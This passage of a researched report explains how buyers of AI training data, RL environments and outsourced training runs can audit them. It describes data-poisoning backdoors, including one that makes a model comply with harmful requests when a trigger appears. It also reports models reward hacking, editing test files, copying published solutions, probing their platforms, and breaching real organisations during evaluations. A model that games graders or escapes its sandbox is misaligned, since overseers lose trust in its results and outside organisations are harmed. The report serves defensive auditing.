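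The buyer has to know the 85% and the 45%, or estimate them from past work. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, also from 2004, removes this requirement. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. If labellers predict on average that 20% will say "flawed" and 80% will say "sound", but 35% say "flawed" and 65% say "sound", then "flawed" scores ln(35/20) = 0.56 and "sound" scores ln(65/80) = −0.21. A further payment rewards accurate predictions.

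Both methods make honesty the best choice only if the other labellers are honest. If everyone in the example agrees to approve everything, each labeller earns $1.66 per item without reading it, compared with an average of about $1.37 for honest work. An honest newcomer who rejects a flawed answer gets only $1.38, so labellers also lose money by breaking the agreement. Using the same chatbot can coordinate labellers' answers just as well, without any agreement between them. The obvious defence is to plant answers that the buyer knows are flawed, because labellers who approve everything will approve those too. Miller and colleagues note that a buyer with some independent knowledge can score labellers directly against it. Peer prediction seems best used as a supplement to planted items, for questions that have no answer key.

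### How many items to inspect

For defects that an inspector can recognise, the buyer can calculate in advance how many items to read. Let *p* be the share of defective items. The chance that one randomly chosen item is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* items are all fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, provided that the delivery is much larger than the sample. If the buyer accepts a chance *b* of seeing no defects at all, then (1 − *p*)ⁿ = *b*, which gives

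*n = ln(b) / ln(1 − p)*.

For a defect rate of 1% and a 5% chance of missing it, the sample size *n* is 299, whether the delivery contains 50,000 items or 50 million. An inspector who catches only 60% of the defects will in effect see a defect rate of 0.6%, which raises the sample to 498.

| True defect rate | Items needed, perfect inspector | Items needed, inspector who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
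| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

An expert who spends ten minutes on each item needs 83 hours to check 498 items. The buyer can plant known defects in the sample to measure how many the inspector misses.

The formula gives the probability of finding at least one defect, but finding one is a poor reason on its own to reject a delivery. If only 0.2% of the items are defective, a sample of 299 will contain a defect about 45% of the time. The contract should therefore state an acceptable defect rate and the number of defects in the sample that leads to rejection. The buyer should choose the items at random after delivery, since a supplier that knows which items the buyer will read can take extra care with those.

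Knowing which contractor produced each item also helps a buyer find bad work. Suppose 100 contractors produced equal shares of a dataset, and everything from one of them is rubbish. A buyer who samples at random needs 299 items to have a 95% chance of including a bad one, while a buyer who takes one item from each contractor is certain to include one in a sample of 100.

### Rare poison

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only on inputs known to whoever planted it, for example after a particular phrase called the trigger. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model size they tried (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Many researchers had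 assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. This was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To separate the effects of model size and data size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

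Attacks using 100 documents failed, but those using 250 succeeded at every model size. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough for noticeable damage, and successful attacks produced a rise of more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

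Smaller experiments had similar results. In one, the team further trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The models behaved normally without the trigger and performed about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests, so a buyer who tested only a model's general abilities would not have noticed the poisoning.

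Suppose 250 of one billion documents are poisoned. A random sample of 100,000 will contain 0.025 of them on average, so it will contain none about 39 times out of 40. By the formula above, a buyer would need to read about 12 million documents for a 95% chance of encountering a poisoned one, and would then have to recognise it. Sampling works much better on small datasets. If 250 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a sample of 299 is almost certain to include one. Purchased fine-tuning data is therefore easier to protect than web text, if the poisoned examples look odd to a reader.

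The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen partly because it is easy to measure during pre-training, and a more complicated backdoor might need more documents. The largest model tested is small by current standards; K2-Horizon's largest model has about 29 times as many weights. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues note that few people have studied how practical it would be to infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data.

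Even with those limits, the result means that a buyer of a very large text collection needs a program to scan every document, since reading a sample is very unlikely to catch a few hundred bad ones. Scanning can find known patterns, and random gibberish is probably among the easier ones to find, but a careful attacker would write something more natural. This makes the record of origins more valuable. A buyer can use it to limit how many documents enter from any one unvetted source, or to trust an item only if it appears on many separate websites, as Carlini and colleagues suggest. The attacker would then have to control more sites to get the same material in.

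### Testing data by its effect

A dataset can pass all these checks and still fail to improve the model. The most direct test is to train a model on it. A full-sized run is too expensive for most purchases, so developers train small models on the datasets and hope that large models would rank them the same way.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small training runs correctly predict which of two collections of text will produce the better large model. The researchers trained 1,050 models on 25 collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three random starting points for each combination. Across all pairs of collections, the one that produced the better model at 150 million weights also did so at 1 billion about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They trained each model on 100 tokens per weight, so computing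 grows with the square of model size, and the 150-million-weight model needs only about 2% as much as the largest.

Still, 25 collections make 300 pairs, so an 80% success rate means about 60 wrong choices. Many of these are probably between collections of similar value, where a wrong choice matters little. For some collections, repeated runs of the largest model differed by as much as two percentage points on most tests solely because of the random starting point and data order. A single trial therefore can't confirm a supplier's promise of a one-point gain.

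The choice of test matters as well. Small models predicted the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a tiny fraction of the computing required for HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they were barely useful at any size. Small models often can't answer hard questions, so Magnusson and colleagues also looked at the probability the model gave the correct answer, which can rise before the model starts getting answers right. Using this probability, they got more than 80% of the comparisons right on five well-known tests, including two of programming, with 0.01% of the computing. Fitting a curve through results at several sizes, a common and more elaborate method, did no better than ranking the collections at one size.

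All these models used training settings chosen by a standard formula for each size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that using identical settings makes the comparison unfair, because a real training team will tune the settings to the data it receives. They compared a well-known web dataset, DCLM, with a version from which more near-duplicates had been removed. The original was better at one learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights), but the stricter version was better at a slightly higher rate. Reversals like this make it risky to buy two components separately. In this case, a buyer can't decide how thoroughly to remove duplicates without knowing the training recipe.

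A simplified calculation suggests why this happens. If *η* is the learning rate, one training step changes the model's error on the test data by approximately

*−ηa + ½η²c*,

where *a* measures how well the training data points the model in the right direction and *c* measures the harm from moving too far in one step. Suppose dataset A has *a* = 10 and *c* = 40, while dataset B has *a* = 8 and *c* = 10. At a learning rate of 0.05, A reduces the error by 0.45 and B by 0.39. At 0.2, A reduces it by 1.2 and B by 1.4, so B is now the better dataset.

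When *η* is very small, the second term almost disappears, so Wang and colleagues recommend running small trials with a tiny learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets with a model of about 125 million weights and compared the ranking with that of a model with 1 billion weights, tuned separately for each dataset. The correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95 when the small model's learning rate was 30 to 300 times smaller than usual (the paper gives two different figures for this rate). Lowering the rate adds no expense, so it is worth trying, but neither this study nor DataDecide checked its rankings on a model larger than 1 billion weights, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger. Both studies also concern pre-training text, so they provide little evidence about a few thousand expert answers for fine-tuning.

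A buyer who runs such a trial should use its own data mixture and training recipe, and draw the trial data at random from the full delivery, because a sample chosen by the supplier may be better than the rest.

A buyer who wants to pay each supplier for its measured contribution has to account for overlap between contributions. Suppose a model scores 50 without new data, 54 with data from either of two suppliers and 55 with both. Tested alone, each supplier's data adds 4 points, which makes 8 in total, although the two together add only 5. Each adds only 1 point if it is added after the other's. The *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide joint gains, averages a supplier's contribution over every order in which the suppliers' data could be added. Here it gives each supplier 2.5 points, and the shares always add up to the total gain.

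The calculation needs a result for every combination of suppliers, so ten suppliers would require 1,024 training runs, or an approximation from fewer. It can also reward cheating. If the first supplier sells a copy of its dataset under a second company name, the Shapley shares become 1.5 points for each of its two companies and 2 for its rival. The first supplier's total share rises from 2.5 to 3 points, although the copy adds nothing to the model. A buyer who wants to pay by contribution therefore has to remove duplicates across all its suppliers' data before measuring contributions.

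## Checking purchased tasks, graders and test environments

An RL environment is software that produces training data as it runs, whereas a dataset stays fixed while the buyer reads it. Auriel W, who has worked on RL for Google's Gemini models, warned in a 2026 guest post for the newsletter Latent Space that a faulty environment adds noise and can also teach the model the wrong lesson and ruin a training run.

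Most deliveries have four parts: a container, tools, tasks and graders. The container is a package with an operating system, programs and files, which the buyer can start afresh for every attempt. The tools let the model act inside the container, for example by running commands or clicking buttons in a copy of a sales program. The buyer should also ask for a reference solution to every task, because several checks require one.

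### What a bad task costs

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed, and a price of $20,000 is possible but rare. Copies of software cost extra, about $20,000 for a simple copy of a website and, according to one interviewee, around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that RL training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Mechanize has an interest in making cheap tasks look wasteful, but if its estimate is roughly right, even a task at the top of the usual range costs less than the computing spent on it.

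Suppose half of one supplier's $200 tasks are sound, compared with 90% of another's $2,000 tasks, and training on each task takes $2,400 of computing. If the buyer trains on everything, each sound task costs (200 + 2,400) / 0.5 = $5,200 from the cheaper supplier and (2,000 + 2,400) / 0.9 = $4,889 from the more expensive one. If the buyer spends another $200 checking each of the cheaper tasks, and the check finds every bad one before training, each sound task costs 400 / 0.5 + 2,400 = $3,200. Real checks miss some faults, but the buyer can spend quite a lot on checking before it costs more than the computing it saves.

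### Resets, load and silent failures

A script can run the first checks without an AI model. It can leave a file behind in one attempt and look for it in the next. If the file is still there, a model could get credit for work done in an earlier attempt. The script can also change a record and immediately read it back while as many copies of the environment are running as the buyer will use in training. Auriel W gives the example of a simulated sales database that returns data several minutes old under heavy load. A model that makes sensible decisions from the old data is penalized for them and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

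Failures also need to be visible. If the script disconnects a service on purpose, the environment should report an error, but some return a default value or a score of zero. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a model in 147 environments at the company General Reasoning. They audited the environments beforehand but still made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. In 49 of these repositories, they fixed faults that had killed whole sessions. A lost attempt does little harm if the buyer can drop or rerun it, but training treats a false zero as a real result. For instance, if only long programs time out and score zero, the model learns to write short ones.

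Auriel W says that if the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail, the buyer should fix it before looking for faults in the model. Even a 5% limit seems high. RL commonly compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens those that did better than the group's average. If the environment causes 5% of attempts to fail, about 34% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one such failure. If those failures are scored as zero and the model would otherwise have solved the task every time, it learns only from differences in score that the environment caused.

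### Attempts with known scores

A grader must fail an attempt that does nothing, and this is worth testing. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a system for training coding models, lists a fault in which the grader itself applied the reference solution, so a model could have passed an affected task without writing anything. The fault had an incidence of 2.5%.

Other lazy strategies need the same test. In one of the environments Zarov and colleagues audited, the model had to build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score. Faults of this kind turned up in 16 environment repositories, often because one answer was correct in most test cases.

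Zarov and colleagues recommend scoring formulas that give no credit for guessing. Suppose 93 of 100 inputs are invalid and the task is to recognise the valid ones. A program that rejects everything is right 93% of the time. Under such a formula, the score could be the share of valid inputs the program accepts minus the share of invalid inputs it accepts. Rejecting everything then scores 0 − 0 = 0, accepting everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and flipping a coin scores 0 on average.

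The reference solution, by contrast, must pass, and the buyer should run it several times in case the result varies. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) applied both rules in repairing SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks for testing coding models. On all 642 tasks in the repaired version, the reference solution passes and an empty one fails. The team repaired 391 of these tasks individually, and in 228 of those the main fault was in the grading software or the environment. Some graders, for example, tested an entire software project when only one part mattered, so they sometimes ran out of memory or time.

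### Blind solves and pass rates

A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions. OpenAI's auditors found a programming task whose tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the instructions. A correct solution that gives the function another name would fail.

A *blind solve* can reveal this. A second expert gets only what the model will get, and the buyer checks whether the expert's solution passes. Dan and colleagues required a blind solve for every instruction they revised. An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution attempted the revised task, and the team kept the revision only if the engineer's work passed the hidden tests. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review and ruled on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per flagged task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is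 roughly $200 per flagged task, as much as a cheap task costs to buy.

A model can do some of the screening. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, had AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI rate every relevant test in SWE-Gym, a public set of training tasks. When a model flagged a test as possibly too strict, it wrote an alternative solution that followed the instructions, and the team ran the test on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that failed a solution the models rated as reasonable. Either company's model alone, without running any code, matched the final verdict on more than 90% of tasks. A buyer could therefore use a quick pass by one model to choose which tasks an expert should check, although Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a quick pass is good enough for training.

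Practitioners also use pass rates to judge tasks, since RL needs attempts with different scores. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested replacing a task with a harder one once the model solves it around 70% of the time. Pass rates depend on the buyer's model, so a task that was suitable when ordered may be too easy by the time it arrives. The contract should name the checkpoint the buyer will use to measure difficulty.

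Requiring one success in 64 attempts is a rough test. A task with a true pass rate of 2% will have no successes about 27% of the time, so the buyer will sometimes discard a good task. A model may also fail a task for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues gave a small model eight attempts at each task in a sample of 512, 74% of the tasks it never solved had a test that rejected correct solutions, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one of these tasks, adding one sentence to the instructions raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. An expert should review a task that nobody has solved before the buyer pays for it as a hard task.

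### What grader errors do to training

Graders can also accept wrong solutions. Let *s* be the share of attempts that truly succeed and *f* the share of failures that the grader wrongly passes. If the grader accepts every true success, the false share of all rewarded attempts is

*(1 − s)f / (s + (1 − s)f)*.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 attempts succeed and the grader wrongly passes 1% of the failures. The model then gets 200 deserved rewards and 98 undeserved ones, so about a third of its rewards are false. The share falls quickly as the model improves:

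| Attempts that truly succeed | False share of rewards if the grader passes 1% of failures | If it passes 5% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 71% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% |
| 30% | 2% | 10% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 2% |

The same errors weaken the one-success rule. If a grader has a 1% chance of passing each failed attempt, independently of the others, an impossible task has a 47% chance of at least one recorded success in 64 attempts and a 72% chance in 128.

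Real graders are less regular than this. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different passing solutions and found that at least 26% were wrong because they broke something that had worked before. The share was between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, whereas the table predicts a steep fall. A high pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the grader is reliable.

A false reward does more harm if the model can learn to earn it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic graders. If errors occur at random, they shrink the average learning signal by a factor of about *1 − f − r*, where *f* is the share of incorrect solutions the grader accepts and *r* is the share of correct solutions it rejects. With *f* at 1% and *r* at zero, the factor is 0.99. Training would barely slow down even if a third of the rewards were false, because they would be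 spread across many kinds of failed attempts. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance for such errors varies.

A false reward that the model can trigger at will is much more dangerous. In an experiment with arithmetic tasks, the grader wrongly passed any answer that contained a certain word. The model trained with it had a true success rate of 0.6%, compared with 86% for a model trained with a correct grader. Earning a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking, and the habit can spread to other behaviour. A grader's 99% accuracy therefore gives little assurance if the model can find the other 1%.

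### Searching for loopholes

The buyer can ask a strong model to pass the tests without solving the task. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tried this on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of programming tasks. A solution counted only if it passed the tests and, when run, behaved differently from the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found such a solution for 22% of the tasks. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged 58% over three runs. Many of the differences appeared only in cases the instructions didn't mention. Excluding those differences lowers the figures to 8% for Sonnet 4 and 22% for Sonnet 5.5.

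A result like "we found no loopholes" therefore means little unless the supplier says which model searched and how many times. Repeating the same search helps, since the newer model beat 28 or 29 tasks in each run but 35 across all three. It is also inexpensive, as Rajan spent about $14 on model calls for these checks. A buyer should search again whenever it gets a stronger model, because it may train that model next.

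Tests added to close a loophole can make the grader reject correct solutions. In Rajan's experiments, 62% of the extra tests that a model wrote to block wrong solutions also rejected the reference solution. Even after the faulty tests were removed, a model acting as judge was wrong on 38% of the verdicts that could be checked by running the code. The buyer should run each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong solution it is meant to block.

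Many environments leave the answer where the model can find it. Zarov and colleagues found 60 that revealed some form of the reference answer, often in the feedback after a failed attempt. *LEGO-RL* reports that models read the project's saved history at rates of 4.6% to 20.5% and edited test files at rates of 2.4% to 19.4% before its defences were in place. On SWE-Bench Pro, one frontier model copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it appeared to solve. When Dan and colleagues blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. They now also grade every solution in a fresh container, so that other changes the model made to its working environment don't affect the score.

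The buyer should repeat the search after every repair, because one fix is rarely enough. After Zarov and colleagues removed old solutions from the saved history in one environment, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the code or the solution from the internet instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

### Reading transcripts

Someone also has to read what the models did. Auriel W recommends going through transcripts and sorting failures by whether the model or the environment caused them. The buyer should sample rewarded attempts to find false passes and, separately, failed attempts to find false rejections. The sample-size formula for datasets applies here too.

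Scores can show where to start checking. Zarov and colleagues looked for large clusters of attempts with exactly the same score, which often meant that a constant answer was earning it. They also examined the three highest-scoring sessions in every environment. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) uses an AI agent as an auditor, which reads four attempts at each task side by side, along with the tests and the reference solution, and flags any passing attempt that it considers wrong.

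Rajan estimated how many wrong solutions had passed their tests and entered two public collections of successful attempts that developers had used for fine-tuning. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of 873 attempts from one collection to be wrong, and 5.4% of 485 from the other. All of these attempts had code that differed from the reference solution, and no person checked the model's labels. Other reviews of the 873 attempts support rates from 6.4% to 10.5%. The wrong solutions include one that checked for the exact case used in the test, and a login component that had lost some of its security checks.

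### A training trial

The last check is to train on the tasks. Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether the earlier checks are worth doing. They trained a model with 9 billion weights separately on 512 original SWE-Gym tasks and on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs of each. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Training on the original tasks did not improve scores on SWE-Bench Pro.

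With three runs each, neither gain is quite two standard errors from zero. But averaged over the two tests, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on the original ones. The experiment covered only one small model and one source of tasks, and most of the difference between the task sets came from replacing bad tasks rather than repairing them.

The team also tried a simpler alternative, dropping only the tasks the model never solved, but this brought no gain over the original set. The model learns almost nothing from a task it never solves, so removing such tasks saves computing but has little effect on training. The harmful tasks were ones that the model sometimes solved for the wrong reason. One called for a warning message without giving its wording, but the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original software. Training then rewarded the attempts that happened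 to reproduce that sentence. About a fifth of the comparisons the model could learn from involved tasks whose tests rejected correct solutions.

A buyer running a trial has to measure the result on separate tasks with other graders, because the purchased grader produces the training score. The set without the never-solved tasks had the highest training scores, but its models did no better on the separate tests. A trial can also be too short to show a difference. Results for the original and audited sets stayed close for the first 40 of 80 training steps and diverged afterwards, so a buyer who stopped halfway would have seen little reason to prefer the audited tasks.

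Removing false passes had a less certain effect. New tests that caught a quarter of them did not measurably change the model's scores on other tasks. But those tasks' graders can also accept wrong solutions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had become more careful.

### Defect rates in published task sets

Suppliers of private environments seldom publish their defect rates, so a buyer has to start from audits of public ones. The highest rate comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which reports serious faults in 59.4% of 138 audited problems. OpenAI chose those 138 from the full set of 500 because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs, so faulty tasks were bound to be common among them. The audit found 82 faulty problems, which shows only that at least 16% of the full set is faulty. That is still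 discouraging, because three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's next audit, published in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, was broader. An automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. People did not review the 445 unflagged tasks, and the filter relied partly on models' attempts, so it may have missed faults no model had encountered. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

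The problem also occurs in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The June update, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

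| Task set | What the auditors examined | Chosen because models failed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI) | 138 of 500 problems, at least six engineers each | Yes | 59.4% faulty |
| SWE-Bench Pro (OpenAI) | Filter on all 731 tasks; closer review of 286 | No, but the filter used models' attempts | 27–34% broken |
| SWE-Bench Pro (Dan and colleagues) | All 731 tasks | No | 66% repaired or removed |
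| FrontierMath (Epoch AI) | All 350 problems | No | 42% corrected or removed |
| SWE-Gym (Zhang and colleagues) | 2,001 tasks, judged by AI models with executed tests | No | 55% reject a reasonable solution |

Dan and colleagues' 66% does not contradict OpenAI's 30%, because the definitions differ. Dan and colleagues counted any task whose own files they changed, including 15 that they only reworded. Some tasks also remained flawed after repair. Rajan's attacking model tried 100 of the repaired tasks and found wrong solutions that passed 23 of them.

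Most of these tasks came from old software projects whose tests were written for another purpose, and a supplier that writes tasks from scratch may produce fewer faulty ones. Even so, a buyer with no other information should expect between a fifth and a half of unaudited tasks to have a fault. A sensible buyer would make payment depend on an audit of a random sample and set aside time for repairs.

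### Keeping the model inside

Any check that runs a model in an environment assumes that the model can't affect anything outside it. In 2026 this assumption failed in several evaluations. Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. It also disclosed that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The public heard about the breaches as something Claude models had done. A developer that buys its environments should expect the public to attribute a similar breach to its own model, whatever the contract says about fault.

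The same month, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

A model can't breach a real organisation without some route to it, and a simple acceptance test has a good chance of exposing a network left open by mistake. Before any model enters the environment, the buyer runs a script inside it with all the permissions the model will have. The script tries to contact a server that the buyer owns on the public internet, and the environment passes only if the server's log stays empty. The buyer should also leave a message in one running copy of the environment and check that no other copy can read it. Neither test proves that a capable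 model couldn't find another way out, because a script only tries the routes its author thought of.

The timing of the test matters because many environments need the internet to install software during setup. Zarov and colleagues switch to stricter network rules before the model's first command and close every connection left over from setup. They enforce the rules outside the container, where the model can't change them. Some tasks still need to download software during an attempt, so the rules allow particular sites and block everything else. Dan and colleagues use stricter rules that let the container reach only the server that runs the model during an attempt.

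Zarov and colleagues saw agents probing the platform itself in 25 environments, but found no case of an agent obtaining passwords or other credentials. The buyer should repeat the containment test after every update to the environment, and again on the machines that will be used for training, because a container sealed on the supplier's network may not be sealed on the buyer's.

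## Checking training runs on someone else's machines

A buyer with sound data and tasks still has to train a model on them, usually on chips that belong to another company. If the buyer rents the chips and trains the model itself, it mainly needs to know whether the hardware works. If it pays a supplier to do the whole training run, it also needs to know whether the supplier did the work, and the finished weights show little about that.

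### Accepting a rented cluster

Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and these usually have to finish each step together, so one slow chip can delay all the others. Before accepting a cluster, a buyer can run every chip at full load for a day or two, measure how fast the chips exchange data, and train a small model that it has trained before. The third test is useful because a cluster can pass the first two and still run the buyer's own software slowly.

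The buyer also pays for hours in which the training makes no progress. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours, though useful training still took up more than 90% of the time. Google's first technical report on its Gemini models (2023) says that faster recovery raised this share from 85% to 97% in Google's largest training job. Price comparisons should include this share, because a lower hourly price can mean a higher cost per useful hour. At $1.80 per chip-hour and 75% useful time, a useful hour costs $2.40, which is more than the $2.22 it costs at $2.00 and 90%.

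Each interruption wastes the time it takes to restart plus the time since the last checkpoint, which averages half the interval between checkpoints. A run that stops every 186 minutes, as Meta's did, and takes 10 minutes to restart loses 15 minutes per interruption, or 8% of its time, if it saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes. With hourly checkpoints, it loses 40 minutes, or 22%. The provider controls how often chips fail, but the buyer usually controls the checkpoints, so a contract that promises 90% useful time is likely to lead to disputes over who caused a shortfall. Promises about the number of interruptions and the time to replace a chip are easier to enforce.

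Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers without reporting an error, which is called *silent data corruption*. Meta attributed six of its 419 interruptions to this problem, or one every nine days. At that rate, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would have one about every 144 days. Google expected such errors to affect its Gemini training every week or two. The true rates may be higher because unnoticed errors aren't counted. A 2023 study of more than a million ordinary processors at the Chinese company Alibaba found this kind of fault in about 3.6 of every 10,000.

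The buyer can find such chips by running the same calculation on every chip and looking for results that disagree. The results should match to the last digit if the chips are of the same type and run the same software in a mode that fixes the order of operations. The buyer should repeat this test during the run, because a chip can develop a fault after the cluster has passed.

### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

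The process check for a training run repeats some steps and compares the weights, so it relies on the same agreement between machines. But an honest supplier can fail it, because computers round almost every number they calculate, and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

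A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU types split it differently. Software can also change the result. A *kernel*, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, may multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once, or in two instructions that each round. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) traces differences between generations of NVIDIA chips to the individual multiply-and-add instruction. Most training software has a mode that gives the same result every time on one machine, but two types of machine can still give different results in that mode.

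These tiny differences grow over thousands of steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, settings and random seed, and the weights drifted further and further apart. A buyer that insists on an exact match would therefore reject honest work, but if it allows some difference, a dishonest supplier can try to hide a change within it.

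Their solution is to calculate with 64-bit numbers and round every intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most of the differences, which start in the last few digits. But some results fall almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one chip rounds them up while another rounds them down. The supplier therefore logs its rounding directions, and the auditor copies them where the two chips would disagree. The team used this method to exactly reproduce the training of an image classifier with 23 million weights and the fine-tuning of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. It worked for every pairing of the three GPU types.

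Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 40 gigabytes for fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens. The auditor needed only about 20 log entries per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

Later systems avoid the log by fixing the order of every calculation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that does this. With it, training a language model with about 1 billion weights took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and almost five times as long on the much weaker T4. The library worked with 32-bit numbers and on one GPU at a time, so it could not yet handle a run on a cluster.

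The same company, Gensyn, has since removed that limit. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a model with 1.61 billion weights on a cluster. Anyone can replay any single step on one ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. This also required fixing the order in which the machines read the data and combined their results. They published the dataset and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The model is still far from frontier scale, since the largest K2-Horizon model has more than 200 times as many weights.

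Other work makes exact checks possible on standard hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes how to reproduce an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using a common 16-bit number format.

### Recomputing part of the run

When a rerun gives identical weights, the buyer can check a long run by sampling it. The procedure has five steps:

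1. The buyer and the supplier agree on the starting weights, the data, its order and the training settings.
2. During training, the supplier computes a hash of the model's state after every step and saves a full checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. After the last step, the supplier sends the buyer all the hashes, so that it can't change its records later.
4. The buyer picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch between two neighbouring checkpoints.
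5. For each segment, the buyer gets the first checkpoint, confirms its hash, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the hash of the second checkpoint.

As with samples from a dataset, the buyer must not reveal its choice too early, in this case before the third step. According to Xia and colleagues, each checkpoint must also contain, besides the weights, the running averages that determine the size of the next change to each weight, the position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule, and the state of the random-number generator. Without these, the buyer's rerun would diverge from the supplier's run even if the supplier had done everything right.

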